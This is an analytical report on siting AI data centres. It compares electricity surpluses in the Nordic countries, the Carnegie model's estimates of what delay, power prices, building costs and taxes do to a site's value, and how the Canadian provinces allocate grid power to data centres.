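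In a dry year, Norway's electricity exports shrink first. As reservoirs fall, hydropower producers save water for the winter and charge more for what they release, which also raises imports. A drop of about a tenth in hydropower output would eliminate a normal year's exports. A cluster that relied on that surplus would still draw 8.76 TWh, and Norway would have to import the shortfall.

In a drought, Norway could usually import the electricity it lacked. It can import about 9 GW, and wind farms elsewhere in northern Europe have made winter shortages less likely. Norway would probably avoid blackouts and the cluster would keep running, but everyone's electricity would cost more. In 2021 and 2022, low Norwegian reservoirs coincided with Russia's cuts in gas supplies to Europe, and southern Norway had record prices. A drought is therefore most dangerous when Norway's neighbours are short of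 power too, and a wind lull or fuel crisis can easily affect several countries at once.

Quebec and Iceland also depend heavily on hydropower, and Iceland can't import any electricity in a dry year. Countries with nuclear power have bad years when reactors go offline. Up to 26 of France's 56 reactors were out of service in the winter of 2022/23. In February 2026 the operator of Oskarshamn 3, a 1.4 GW Swedish reactor, announced that valve checks followed by annual maintenance would keep it offline until late May. A host should therefore measure its surplus in a bad year, when Norway's could well be zero.

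### Other claims on the same power

The Washington Examiner article argues that Norway can absorb the growth of data centres without destabilising its energy system. NVE is less optimistic and expects demand to rise from 142 TWh in 2025, adjusted for the mild weather, to 157 TWh in 2030, while normal generation rises only from 158 to 161 TWh. The normal surplus would fall to about 4 TWh, less than half of what a 1 GW cluster needs. NVE also expects the peak margin to shrink to 1.2 GW.

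Data centres account for about 5 TWh of the growth. Most of the rest comes from transport, industry, and oil and gas installations that are switching to electricity. Electrifying the Melkøya gas plant in the far north will add 3 TWh of demand, a third of northern Norway's present surplus. The plant will also close gas turbines that now generate 1.4 TWh a year. If Norway gave a single AI campus all 5 TWh of the expected data-centre growth and the remaining 4 TWh of surplus, it could power one 1 GW cluster but would have almost nothing left to export in a normal year.

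New power plants won't do much to change this before 2030. Since 2022, Norway has added about 0.6 TWh of annual generation each year, hardly any of it from wind. At that pace, a 1 GW cluster would use up nearly 15 years of additions. NVE expects much more offshore wind by 2035, but only if politicians and developers make the necessary decisions now.

Forecasts of data-centre demand are uncertain. The Norwegian government's *A data centre industry for a greener future* gives NVE's forecast for 2030 as 6 TWh, which NVE has since raised to about 8 TWh. In the newer forecast, NVE gives a project a 25% chance once it has reserved grid capacity, 50% after an investment decision and 75% once construction has begun. Data centres had reserved 3,500 MW by March 2026. If developers built all of it, the sites would use 21.5 TWh a year, well above the normal surplus. NVE notes that few current projects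 have been cancelled so far, but that developers shelved many of the data centres they were planning in 2019.

Sweden's surplus depends more on industrial plants that don't exist yet. In Svenska kraftnät's high-demand forecast, demand grows by 43 TWh between 2025 and 2030, which is more than Sweden exported in 2025. If generation stayed at 168 TWh, the country would be 9 TWh short, though wind power is still growing. But industry may need less. Energimyndigheten has lowered its forecast for hydrogen, which drives much of the expected growth, because steel and fuel projects are late. Svenska kraftnät's 2026 long-term analysis also forecasts lower demand than the previous edition, according to the trade site BalticWind.EU, and Svenska kraftnät warns that a handful of large projects could change the total sharply. A developer could use the power that a delayed steelworks leaves free, but a government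 that still wants the steelworks may be reluctant to commit that power for decades.

Clusters compete with heating and air conditioning for electricity when demand is highest. Norway relies heavily on electric heating, so demand peaks in cold spells, when hydropower plants can have less capacity available and the wind may be weak. A cluster adds its full load to that peak. In hot countries such as the UAE, air conditioning pushes demand to its peak in summer, when the data centre's own cooling also needs the most power.

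Exports are a competing use too, because the importing countries depend on them. In its peak hour, Sweden sent 1.3 GW to Poland and Lithuania and 1.2 GW to Finland while importing from other neighbours. All three are allies of the United States, and if a cluster took that power, they would have to replace it, perhaps by burning gas. Statnett expects Nordic data centres to use 28 TWh in 2030, up from 8 TWh in 2024, according to Argus' *Nordic data centres to support power demand growth* (2026). That increase equals almost half of the region's 2025 surplus.

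### National totals and single sites

Phillips-Robins and colleagues use total generation to argue that allies have more to offer than the Gulf. India alone generated about 1,900 TWh in 2023, more than twice the Gulf's roughly 800 TWh. In 2024 the United States, its main allies and India together generated nearly three times as much as the United States alone. The allies and India therefore generate roughly ten times as much as the Gulf.

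Total generation is a fair way to compare the scale of power systems. Ten 1 GW clusters at full load would use 11% of the Gulf's generation but only about 1% of the generation of the allies and India. A larger system can more easily cope with a wrong forecast or a broken power plant. But most of the allied output already has buyers, and a surplus in Australia can't power a cluster in Finland. Total generation is a poor guide to spare electricity even between neighbours. Norway and Sweden generate nearly the same amount, yet Sweden exported about 50% more than Norway in 2025, while Norway had much more to spare at the winter peak.

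Total generation also doesn't show how fast a country can increase it. A host that builds power plants quickly may not need a surplus. Considering building speed favours the UAE, where officials can order state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, and counts against Norway.

A developer can calculate three limits in gigawatts: the region's yearly surplus in TWh divided by 8.76, its peak margin, and the free capacity at the substation. The smallest is the most a site can draw without imports from other regions. Northern Norway has a normal surplus of 9 TWh, enough for about 1 GW, and a peak margin of 1.4 GW. But with reservations on hold, a large new customer can't get any capacity there. Even if Statnett lifts the pause, NVE expects the peak margin to fall to 0.9 GW by 2030 and the surplus to halve, which would leave enough for only about 0.5 GW.

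A region without spare electricity can still host data centres if it has good lines to import power. Most of the growth in Norwegian data-centre consumption in 2025 came from two sites, one in central Norway and one in the south-east, the two parts of the country that can't meet their own peak demand.

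## What delay, electricity prices and building costs do to a site's value

A region with surplus power can offer a developer cheaper electricity, an earlier start, or both. The Carnegie model makes the two comparable in dollars. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the same standard data centre in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each site, they calculated the *life-cycle value*, the present value of all its future cash flows.

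### How the Carnegie model works

The data centre draws 100 MW and runs Nvidia's GB200 chips. A hyperscaler builds it on an empty site and pays for it out of its own profits.

Each chip earns $10 an hour when in use, which is 70% of the time. The lowest on-demand price in May 2026 was $10.50. If the owner keeps the chips for its own work, the $10 is the value of that work to the owner. Cooling and other overheads take about 13 MW of the site's power, and machines other than the AI servers take about 9 MW. The remaining 78 MW can power about 39,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. At 730 hours a month, they earn about $200 million a month once the site is full.

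That income falls over time because rents drop whenever Nvidia releases a better chip. Monthly revenue could fall into the tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips, which happens every four years in the model. Each new generation of chips then earns about as much as the last.

Costs, which include construction, electricity, staff, taxes and equipment, vary by country, and so does the time it takes to get power. Every site then takes another year to fill up. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model each country twice, once with the developer waiting for a grid connection and once with small gas turbines or engines powering the site until the connection arrives, and report the average.

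Last, they discount the cash flows from 12 years of operation at 6% a year after inflation, their estimate of a large technology company's cost of capital. They then add a terminal value, a lump sum for what the site is worth afterwards, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. For the United States, the total is roughly $10 billion.

The site costs far less than that to build. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost at about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. The first figure is a little above the $38 billion Epoch AI gives elsewhere. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives a range of $35 to $60 billion to build a 1 GW site and about $1 billion a year to run it. On most of these figures, a 100 MW site costs $3 to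 $4.5 billion, and one year at the opening rent would bring in $2.4 billion.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reaches a similar result for one rack of 72 chips. The rack costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and $190,000 a year to run. Renting it out for a year at on-demand prices brings in more than the two costs combined. Few investments pay back this fast, and the high profits affect almost every result of the Carnegie model.

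### Why a year's delay costs half a billion dollars

In the model, a one-year delay reduces the value of the American data centre by $543 million, or about 5.5%. A simple calculation gives a similar result. If every cash flow arrives a year late, the $10 billion is worth $10 billion / 1.06 = $9.434 billion, a loss of $566 million. For a six-month delay, the model gives a loss of $353 million and the simple calculation gives $287 million. For 18 months, the losses are $877 million and $837 million. The model's results for short delays are uneven because it discounts in whole years.

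Delaying a site by a year costs roughly the site's value multiplied by the discount rate. A developer whose capital costs 10% a year would lose $909 million by opening a $10 billion site a year late. The 10% rate applies to companies that borrow heavily, while the model describes a hyperscaler with cheap capital.

This method treats the first year's revenue as postponed. That is reasonable as long as the developer hasn't yet paid for the chips, which usually arrive last. But if the developer has signed a long-term contract for chips and they arrive before the site has power, they lose value while they sit unused.

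Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, count all the chips' time during the wait as lost. They value each idle hour of an H100 chip at $2.40, the market rent, so a year's wait for 100,000 chips costs $2.1 billion. Their site draws up to 131 MW, which makes the cost about $1.6 billion per 100 MW, three times the Carnegie figure. This estimate is probably too high for a developer that can postpone its chip order or put the chips in another building, but it may be too low for a company racing to train a better model, since an hour of frontier training could be worth more than the market rent.

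Newkirk and colleagues used this value to compare ways of powering a data centre across the continental United States. Electricity from solar panels with batteries costs about 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in West Texas, while grid electricity costs 5.5 cents in Houston. The grid is usually the cheapest option on energy cost alone. But a solar site takes two years to build, an on-site gas plant four, and a grid connection two and a half to five. When Newkirk and colleagues add the value of the computing lost to these delays, solar becomes the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or 55% if developers can get gas plants running in three years.

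This study's grid waits come from queues for power plants, so they may overstate the waits for data centres. Even so, solar would be a better choice than the grid at the median site if chips rented for more than $1.61 an hour, which is well below the market price. This supports the main Carnegie finding by a different method, at least for the United States.

In the study, raising a site's availability from 90% to 99% of hours is worth about 20 cents per kilowatt-hour in saved computing. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% is worth roughly a tenth of that, and doing so with solar and batteries costs more than it saves everywhere in the country. If the Carnegie data centre shut down for 52 hours a year, the length of time Sweden was a net importer last winter, it would lose about $14 million of revenue in its first full year. Over 12 years, these shutdowns would cost less than a three-month delay.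 A developer should therefore accept a connection that the grid operator can occasionally interrupt if it comes a few months sooner.

### What cheap electricity is worth

The table shows how much other changes would reduce the value of the American data centre, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The last column converts each loss into the length of delay that would cause the same loss, at a discount rate of 6%.

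| Change | Loss of value | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | 9 months |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million | 7 months |
| Electricity price rises by 50% | $221 million | 5 months |
| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $172 million | 4 months |
| Immediate tax deduction for equipment ends | $61 million | 1 month |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | $60 million | 1 month |
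| 5% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | $43 million | 1 month |

The American electricity price in the model is 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, including grid charges. A 100 MW site at full load uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, so its electricity costs about $66 million a year, which the site earns in ten days when it is new.

The effect of electricity prices on a site's value is proportional, so a 50% rise lowers the value half as much as a 100% rise. Free electricity would therefore add about $441 million, which is less than a one-year delay takes away. A host offering electricity at half the American price could take about five months longer than the United States and still match the value of an American site, all else being equal. Spare power is valuable mainly because it can shorten the wait for a connection, so a region with a large surplus but a long queue has little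 to offer a developer in a hurry.

However, electricity can matter more than delay, because prices can differ between countries by more than a factor of two. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that British industrial electricity costs about three times as much as American. By the same proportional rule, tripling the American price would cost about $880 million, as much as an 18-month delay. A typical British project takes only ten months longer than an American one, a delay that costs about $470 million. So expensive electricity probably hurts Britain more than slow construction does.

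The consultancy McKinsey also gives electricity more weight. It compared the cost of building and running a 100 MW AI data centre, excluding chips, in eastern China, Northern Virginia, Singapore, northern Sweden and London. The cost ranged from about $200 per megawatt-hour in China to almost $380 in London, and electricity prices accounted for nearly 60% of the difference. At full load, the difference comes to $158 million a year, and over 12 years it would outweigh a one-year delay.

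McKinsey analyzes the business of a landlord who supplies the building and power while tenants bring the chips. Such a landlord collects $150 to $200 per kilowatt each month from large tenants, or $15 to $20 million a month for 100 MW. That is less than a tenth of what the chips initially earn, so the landlord has good reason to care about electricity prices that the chips' owner might barely notice. Even so, McKinsey concludes that a better schedule is often worth more than a lower cost.

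These estimates also depend on the price of computing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%. If revenue were 12% lower, with chips renting at $8.80 an hour, the site would lose about a fifth of its value. A year's delay would then cost roughly $440 million, the same as doubling the price of electricity. Customers who sign multi-year contracts pay less than the on-demand price, so a discount of this size is quite plausible. If AI computing became much cheaper, developers would have more reason to look for cheap power and less reason to hurry.

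### Building, cooling and taxes

Low wages or cheap land can reduce only a small part of a site's capital cost. Computing hardware, which costs much the same everywhere, makes up 70 to 80% of the total, depending on the estimate, and land makes up only about 1%.

KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) shows the same pattern for ordinary cloud data centres. Construction costs 26% more in Britain than in Spain, while the cost of owner-supplied equipment varies by only 8% across Europe. Operating costs other than electricity vary more, mostly because of wages, from $7.1 million a year in Spain to $10.6 million in Britain for a 30 MW site. At 100 MW, that difference would be about $12 million a year, which is less than two days of the Carnegie site's opening revenue.

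High building costs in the Nordic countries more than cancel out the savings from their cold weather. The cold is often cited as an advantage, but it is worth only about $60 million for a 100 MW site. For national building costs, the Carnegie model relies on an index from the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend. The 2025 edition of *Data centre construction cost trends* puts Helsinki and Stockholm at $12.3 per watt and Oslo at $12.4, among the ten most expensive markets in the world, compared with $10.8 for Paris, $9.9 for Atlanta and $9.8 for Phoenix. A 100 MW site would cost about $250 million more to build in Helsinki than in Phoenix, about four times what it would save on cooling.

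Building in the Gulf is cheaper, though not uniformly. Gulf Construction's *AI data centre rush raises alarm over supply chain* reports that the same index put the UAE at $9.2 per watt and Saudi Arabia at $11.3. The advantage over the United States may have grown since. CairoScene's *Middle East Ranked Cheapest Region to Build Data Centres* (2026) gives a regional average of $9.93 in the newest edition, below Europe, Asia and North America. International Business Times' *US Data Center Construction Costs Surge 13%* (2026) attributes the American increase partly to tight electricity supplies and hurried building schedules. On a site like the one in Phoenix, a 13% rise would add nearly $130 million per 100 MW, as much as a delay of two to three months.

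The index covers air-cooled cloud sites. Turner & Townsend find that liquid-cooled AI sites cost 7 to 10% more in the United States, but the firm doesn't yet have enough data to compare those sites worldwide.

Governments have more influence through taxes. American states' incentives for data centres are worth $338 million per site, more than Helsinki's extra building cost, and a host that taxes a developer fully has to make up for them elsewhere. India has announced a tax holiday for foreign-owned AI data centres, which the model leaves out because the rules weren't yet clear. On optimistic assumptions, the holiday could lift India above the United States. An American tariff on servers would also help foreign hosts, since a server shipped from Taiwan to Finland doesn't pass through American customs. A 20% tariff would be worth about four months to them.

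### How fast each country builds, and how they rank

Carnegie estimates time to power at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In most of the other countries, it is between two and three years.

The American figure combines 18 months for sites that start on their own gas power with 30 months for those that wait for the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines would look more like Germany's if developers couldn't bypass the grid queue. A host that doesn't want gas turbines would have to provide a grid connection within 18 months to match the faster American sites.

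The UAE has the highest life-cycle value in the model, 3.5% above the United States, before accounting for the 2026 war. The United States is second, followed by Finland, Canada and India, and Germany is last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall behind Finland, Canada and India to fifth, so those three must be within about 5.4% of the American value. France, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Germany must be further below, because the United States would still rank above them after a year's delay.

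For overflow computing, the relevant comparison is with the developer's next available American site, not a typical one. In this model, a developer with a good site in Texas has no financial reason to go to Finland or Canada, but one whose next American site would take a year longer than usual does. A shorter delay would be enough to make it prefer whichever of the two countries is closer to the United States in value. It would prefer France or Australia only if it expected an American delay of more than a year, or found a French or Australian site that was much faster than normal.

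Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the UAE and the United States lead largely because of speed. But speed explains only part of the UAE's lead over the United States, which is worth about $350 million. Its two-month advantage is worth about $100 million of that. They also calculate that American projects would have to become nine months faster to overtake the UAE, which is much more than the two-month gap. Lower building costs might account for another $60 million, based on prices in the UAE and Phoenix. Lower taxes on profits probably explain much of the rest.

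Cheaper electricity probably doesn't explain why hyperscalers are building data centres in the UAE. *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), compares the cost of building and running a 100 MW data centre there and in the United States. It finds that total costs are similar and that energy is cheaper in the United States, which also has a better climate for data centres and a more developed industry. The main US disadvantages are higher construction costs and slow permits. If total costs are about equal, hyperscalers must have other reasons for going to the UAE. GovAI suggests subsidies, access to Emirati investment and business, an expectation that costs will fall, or insurance against delays at home.

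The two studies are compatible, since costs can be similar while after-tax profits differ. GovAI's comparison leaves out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection, so it can't show whether the wait is shorter in the UAE. Together, the studies suggest that a developer that can get power in the United States at the usual speed has a weak economic case for building in the UAE instead.

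### How reliable the rankings are

Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in their American timelines and moderate to low confidence in the others. For the United States, they started from 20 projects in Epoch AI's database. Those with on-site power took 13 months on average and those on the grid took 25. They then added five months to both figures, because queues have grown and the database may favour unusually fast projects. The adjustment is sensible, but it is more than twice the two-month gap between the United States and the UAE.

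The Emirati figure depends heavily on one project, Stargate UAE. Epoch AI expected the project's 1.4 GW first phase to be complete in January 2028. When GovAI made its comparison, nobody had built a data centre of 100 MW or more in the country. One project with strong government backing may be a poor guide to how fast an ordinary developer could build there.

Like Epoch AI's build times, the model's timelines also leave out the search for a site, early planning and the main permits. For India's grid, the main references are two projects by the American company Colt, in Mumbai and Chennai, with timelines of about three and a half years. But Colt took six years from buying the land to opening a 100 MW site in Mumbai. A country with slow permits but fast construction would therefore look better in the model than it would to a developer starting from nothing.

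Averaging the gas and grid cases also obscures how long some grid connections take. According to figures that Phillips-Robins and colleagues collected from the International Energy Agency and local reporting, the wait can be up to seven years in Germany and Northern Virginia and up to ten in the Netherlands. In Queensland, Australia, the average is a little over two years.

Size is another problem, because a 100 MW site is about a twelfth as large as the biggest one now running. Most costs grow in proportion to size, so delay and electricity prices should have about ten times the effect on a gigawatt site, where a year's delay would cost more than $5 billion. The timelines probably apply less well to larger sites, because a grid that can supply 100 MW within two years may need new power lines to supply a gigawatt. A planned 720 MW site in Northumberland, England, should take nine years to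 reach full operation, though this is an extreme case. The rankings are therefore a better guide to where developers might put inference than to where they could train frontier models.

The model also assumes that a chip earns the same in every country. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked this against the prices of Google's and Amazon's cloud services, prices in most countries fell within a 10% band, but South Korean prices were 23% higher. Earning 10% more revenue would raise a site's value by about 17%, roughly as much as a three-year delay would lower it. With 23% more revenue, South Korea would move from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

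The assumption is fairly safe for overflow computing, because the same American company would use the chips for the same work wherever they were. It is much less safe for a data centre that serves local customers, because some of them might pay extra to keep their data in the country.

The model omits three important candidates, Norway, Sweden and Saudi Arabia. *AI and Energy*, a study by Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues at a Saudi research centre, argues that low electricity prices keep Saudi Arabia competitive despite its cooling needs, provided that prices are stable, hardware is efficient and sites fill up early. Since even free electricity would offset only about nine months of delay, and building in Saudi Arabia costs more than in the UAE or Phoenix, its position would depend mostly on taxes and speed.

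Norway and Sweden should resemble Finland in climate and building costs, so a site there could be worth about as much as a Finnish one if it connected to the grid as quickly and had similar taxes and electricity prices. McKinsey sees cheap electricity as a major advantage for Sweden. In northern Norway, though, if the pause on grid reservations delayed a project by more than nine months, the developer would lose more than it could ever save on electricity.

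## How data centres get power in Canada

Canada's provinces control electricity, so a developer applies to a province for power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank Canada close behind the United States as a place for a 100 MW site, but they model the country as a whole. A developer in Quebec deals with a public utility that runs hydropower dams, while one in Alberta deals with a private market supplied mostly by gas plants. Demand from data centres has grown so fast that none of the four largest provinces now connects large ones simply in order of application.

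### Quebec

Hydro-Québec, the province's utility, must supply almost anyone who asks. For requests of 5 MW or more, though, it needs permission from the minister responsible for the economy and energy, according to a cabinet memorandum (Government of Quebec, 2026). A developer first goes through preliminary stages, receives an offer and confirms in writing that it wants to continue, according to a description of the process in the files of the province's energy regulator (Régie de l'énergie, 2024). Completing these steps does not guarantee approval. The government then compares all the large projects and picks those that would bring Quebec the greatest economic, social and environmental benefits from the available power. A data centre therefore competes with factories and mines as well as other data centres. A newer law, Bill 69, updated the criteria to emphasise responsible use and strategic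 priorities, according to the law firm BLG (2026).

Quebec has offered only small amounts of power. In 2023 it selected eleven projects with a combined 956 MW, according to the Government of Quebec's *Attribution responsable et durable de notre électricité* (2023). A single 1 GW cluster would have needed more than that. The province refused 24 other projects, which had asked for 1,345 MW, and said it might add more from a list of over 14,800 MW, according to the Government of Quebec's *Raccordement d’une puissance de 5 MW et plus*.

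Hydro-Québec has also asked the regulator to approve an average rate of 13 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour (roughly 9 US cents) for data centres above 5 MW, about double what they pay now. Hydro-Québec hoped to introduce the rate in the second half of 2026, with a five-year transition for existing data centres, but the regulator is still holding hearings. Google and a coalition of environmental groups are due to testify in December, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google, other industry actors prepare to face Hydro-Québec in data centres hearing* (2026).

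The increase reflects the cost of new supply. RNCREQ (2026), a group of regional environmental councils, quotes Hydro-Québec's estimates of 12 cents per kilowatt-hour for new energy and C$166 a year for each kilowatt of new capacity. A data centre that runs at 95% of its maximum uses about 8,300 kilowatt-hours a year per kilowatt, so capacity adds 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, for a total of about 14 cents. At today's rate of around 6.5 cents, supplying a 1 GW data centre would cost over C$600 million a year more than it pays, and other customers would have to cover the difference.

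Data-centre and cryptocurrency companies object, through their consultant Power Advisory (2026), that the proposed rate departs from the way Hydro-Québec now divides its costs among customers. It does, because ordinary rates average the cost of cheap power from old dams with that of newer, more expensive supply, while the new rate would charge data centres roughly what the newer supply costs. Whether that is unfair depends on whether new customers have any claim to the old dams' cheap power. RNCREQ warns that developers might build several 4.9 MW sites to stay below the threshold. That could work for some inference, but a gigawatt would take more than 200 such sites.

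The new rate probably wouldn't deter many AI developers. The increase of 6.5 Canadian cents is a little over 60% of the American electricity price in the Carnegie model. It would reduce the value of a 100 MW site by about $275 million, as much as a six-month delay would. Quebec's electricity would go from much cheaper than the American average to about a quarter more expensive. Hydro-Québec's consultants argued at the hearing that 13 cents is still less than data centres pay in most neighbouring jurisdictions. They also expect North American data centres to use 133% more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, according to MTL Blog's *Consultants for Hydro-Québec defend proposal to double energy costs for data centres* (2026).

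In October a Quebec judge struck down two government decrees that supported the rate. According to MTL Blog's *Hydro-Québec maintains plan to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026), the judge found that the government may express concerns to the regulator but may not dictate the result, and Hydro-Québec is still seeking the increase. The Link's *A win for data centres* describes the ruling too broadly, as a rejection of the increase. Jocelyn Allard, president of Quebec's association of industrial electricity users, noted that the government can also sign special contracts with individual rates. A tenant that wanted a gigawatt would probably have to negotiate such a contract with the new Parti Québécois government, which Allard hopes will clarify its energy plans.

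Even a friendly government would have little power to offer soon. Hydro-Québec expects data-centre demand to grow sevenfold by 2035, to more than 1,000 MW, according to Decoder.ca's *Hydro-Québec Targets Data Centre Power Rates* (2026). A single 1 GW tenant would need about that much on its own. In August 2026 Quebec reached a new agreement on hydropower from neighbouring Labrador. Energy Global's *Hydro-Québec secures Québec's energy future* puts it at 6,915 MW, but this includes the existing Churchill Falls plant, which already sends most of its output to Quebec. Much of the rest depends on Gull Island, an unbuilt dam. The agreement makes Quebec's supply after 2035 more secure, but it will add little power for a developer that wants to start in 2028.

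### Ontario

Ontario used to connect data centres on a first-come, first-served basis, as the lawyers Harricks and Shyaka describe, but has since decided to choose among them. The legal basis is Bill 40, whose changes to the Electricity Act took effect in December 2025, according to BLG. The Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines' *Economic and Strategic Assessment Framework for New Data Centres* (2026) put total applications at more than 10,000 MW, compared with a recent provincial peak demand of about 25,000 MW. CP24's *New data centres will pay all energy costs* (2026) gives a lower figure of roughly 7,000 MW for the same month. On either figure, Ontario couldn't connect all the proposed data centres without a great deal of new generation.

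A developer now starts at a new government portal. If its project is above 50 MW and it applied on or after 3 June 2025, the province will judge it by the criteria in a "data centre playbook", as Freeman (2026), in *Ontario moving ahead with plan to charge AI data centres more*, reports. The energy minister, Stephen Lecce, would then be able to approve the connection, with conditions. The Government of Ontario's *Draft Data Centre Playbook* (2026) combines a technical study of the project's effect on the grid with an assessment of its strategic value, which is most important when projects compete for scarce capacity. The ministry's three strategic criteria are:

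- economic development, including jobs, investment and use of local suppliers;
- data security and digital sovereignty, with a preference for Canadian-owned and operated sites;
- investment in the host community, public support and a small environmental impact.

An American hyperscaler is at a disadvantage on the second criterion, though it might reduce this by renting from a Canadian owner. It could compensate on the other criteria by paying for local projects or buying from local firms. The ministry states a preference for Canadian ownership but doesn't require it.

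On 30 November, Ontario also announced that data centres would pay a higher electricity rate than other large industrial users. Lecce said they would pay more than families, small businesses and tariff-exposed industries such as steel. *Ontario proposes its highest power rate for data centres* (Kervin, 2026) describes the rate as the highest in the province. The government would add surcharges for any new power plants and lines that data centres require. The changes depend on legislation that the province has only just announced.

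The new rate ends a discount that data centres can get by using less power at busy times. Ontario recovers much of the cost of its power plants through a charge called the Global Adjustment. Some large customers pay according to their share of total demand in the five busiest hours of the year. If total demand in those hours is 25,000 MW, a 100 MW data centre running at full power pays 0.4% of the charge. If its operator correctly predicts the five hours and cuts its use to 20 MW, it pays 0.08%. The ministry's August proposal would exclude data centres from this scheme.

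Excluding data centres would stop them from shifting their costs to other customers, but it could also remove their main reason to cut back when the grid is short of power. That would be a mistake, because a data centre that can shut down for a few dozen hours a year is much easier to connect. Ontario could avoid this by building a reward for cutting peak demand into the new rate. The ministry asked for advice on how to structure the charges, so the rate may still include one.

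The rate also shows how quickly rules can change. In August the ministry proposed to leave existing data centres on their old rates. By November the province wanted the new rate to cover every data centre above 1 MW, including existing ones. A developer planning to spend tens of billions of dollars on a cluster would want a long contract that protected it from further changes.

Ontario's electricity generation should eventually grow. Nuclear plants supply more than half of the province's electricity, and the government is planning for demand to rise by 90% by 2050, according to *Ontario's big energy plans, explained* (Syed, 2026). The plans include a huge nuclear station at Port Hope, but the government only announced the site in February 2026, and a large nuclear plant takes many years to build. Syed warns that households could pay for the new plants even if the expected demand never arrives.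 A surcharge on data centres would reduce this risk only if the data centres stayed long enough to pay off the plants, which can operate for decades longer than an AI company's business plan is likely to last.

### British Columbia and Alberta

British Columbia limits the power it gives to data centres and makes them compete for it. In October 2025 the province announced that its utility, BC Hydro, would offer 300 MW to AI projects and 100 MW to other data centres every two years. Mines, gas export terminals and ordinary factories don't have to compete. The province is short of power for all these uses. In 2024 BC Hydro asked private companies to build new power plants for the first time in 15 years, according to a legal overview on Mondaq, which also describes progress on five large gas export projects. A 1 GW tenant would have to win the full AI offering in three rounds and part of a fourth.

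Large tenants have more options in Alberta, where private companies generate the electricity and sell it at market prices, so no public utility allocates it. The main limit is the grid. In June 2025 the Alberta Electric System Operator said it would connect up to 1,200 MW of large new customers through 2028, when data centres had already requested more than 16,000 MW. Over 900 MW went to Greenlight, a project near Edmonton whose developers also plan a large gas plant. At the time, the operator was still working on rules for later connections.

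Alberta encourages other developers to bring their own power and has moved to give priority to those that do. A developer that builds its own gas plant needs approval for it from the Alberta Utilities Commission but can largely avoid the grid limit. It also avoids most of the market price of electricity and pays mainly for gas and the plant. This suits Alberta, which produces more gas than any other province. But a developer there has to join the same queue for turbines as one in Texas. If large turbines are sold out through 2028, a newcomer can't make much use of Alberta's gas before 2029 unless it uses many small engines or buys a project that already has its turbines.

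### How much of the 20 GW is real

Canada had about 337 MW of AI data-centre capacity, and companies were planning or developing more than 20 GW, according to a presentation that a federal department prepared in January 2026 for AI minister Evan Solomon to use with foreign investors. The Canadian Press obtained the document and reported on it in July (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects*, 2026). Solomon's office said he never used the presentation or cited the 20 GW figure, and government spokespeople said the country would build much less.

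Companies will almost certainly not build all 20 GW of the data centres proposed in Canada. At full load, they would use 175 TWh a year, more than Norway generated in 2025. The queues in Ontario (10 GW) and Alberta (16 GW) together exceed the national figure, though some developers may have applied in several places for one project. The Norwegian regulator NVE gives a data centre that has reserved grid capacity a 25% chance of being built. If the same were true of all 20 GW in Canada, companies would build 5 GW. Many Canadian projects haven't reserved capacity yet, so even 5 GW could be too high for grid-connected sites.

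Little of the 20 GW can be hydropower from Quebec or British Columbia. Hydro-Québec's forecast implies about 850 MW of growth in Quebec by 2035, and five of British Columbia's rounds would add 2,000 MW, for a total of less than 3 GW over a decade. Ontario has a mix of nuclear, hydro and gas, while the biggest Alberta projects rely on gas. Synapse Real Estate plans a complex with 1.4 GW of gas-fired generation at Olds, north of Calgary. Investor Kevin O'Leary's Wonder Valley project, in the north-west of the province, would eventually use 7.5 GW. Together, the two projects come to nearly 9 GW, about three times what Quebec and British Columbia are likely to offer. Most of Canada's electricity comes from low-carbon sources, but a large AI campus there could easily run on gas.

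The 20 GW figure also combines early proposals with much more advanced projects. According to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026), developers generally need large customers to commit before they can borrow the money to build. The telecoms company Bell, which has many business customers of its own, plans a 1.2 GW data centre in Saskatchewan, with nearly four times the capacity of all the AI data centres the federal presentation counted. There is much less reason to count a project from a land company that has a site and a gas supply but no tenant. The most certain figure is still the 337 MW that Canada already has, about a quarter of what SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone draws in Memphis.

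### Federal policy

The federal government can't make a province connect a data centre, but it can provide money and try to influence the rules. Its AI strategy of June 2026 includes plans for a large data-centre buildout, as Global News' *What are AI data centres?* describes. In September the government added principles that call for data centres to protect other electricity customers, limit their water use, show local benefits and add strategic value, according to Kervin (2026) in *Canada sets framework for responsible data centre development*. These principles overlap heavily with Ontario's criteria, so a developer that satisfies one government should find it easier to satisfy the other.

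In its November budget, the government promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 MW of "sovereign" compute. It plans to use backstops, which are guarantees against losses, and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy a certain amount of a product. These are meant to help startups compete for data-centre capacity, because developers usually prefer a rich foreign customer with a strong credit rating to a Canadian startup that might not exist in three years. Scott reports that the government seems likely to group startups together and guarantee their purchases, which would make them a safer customer.

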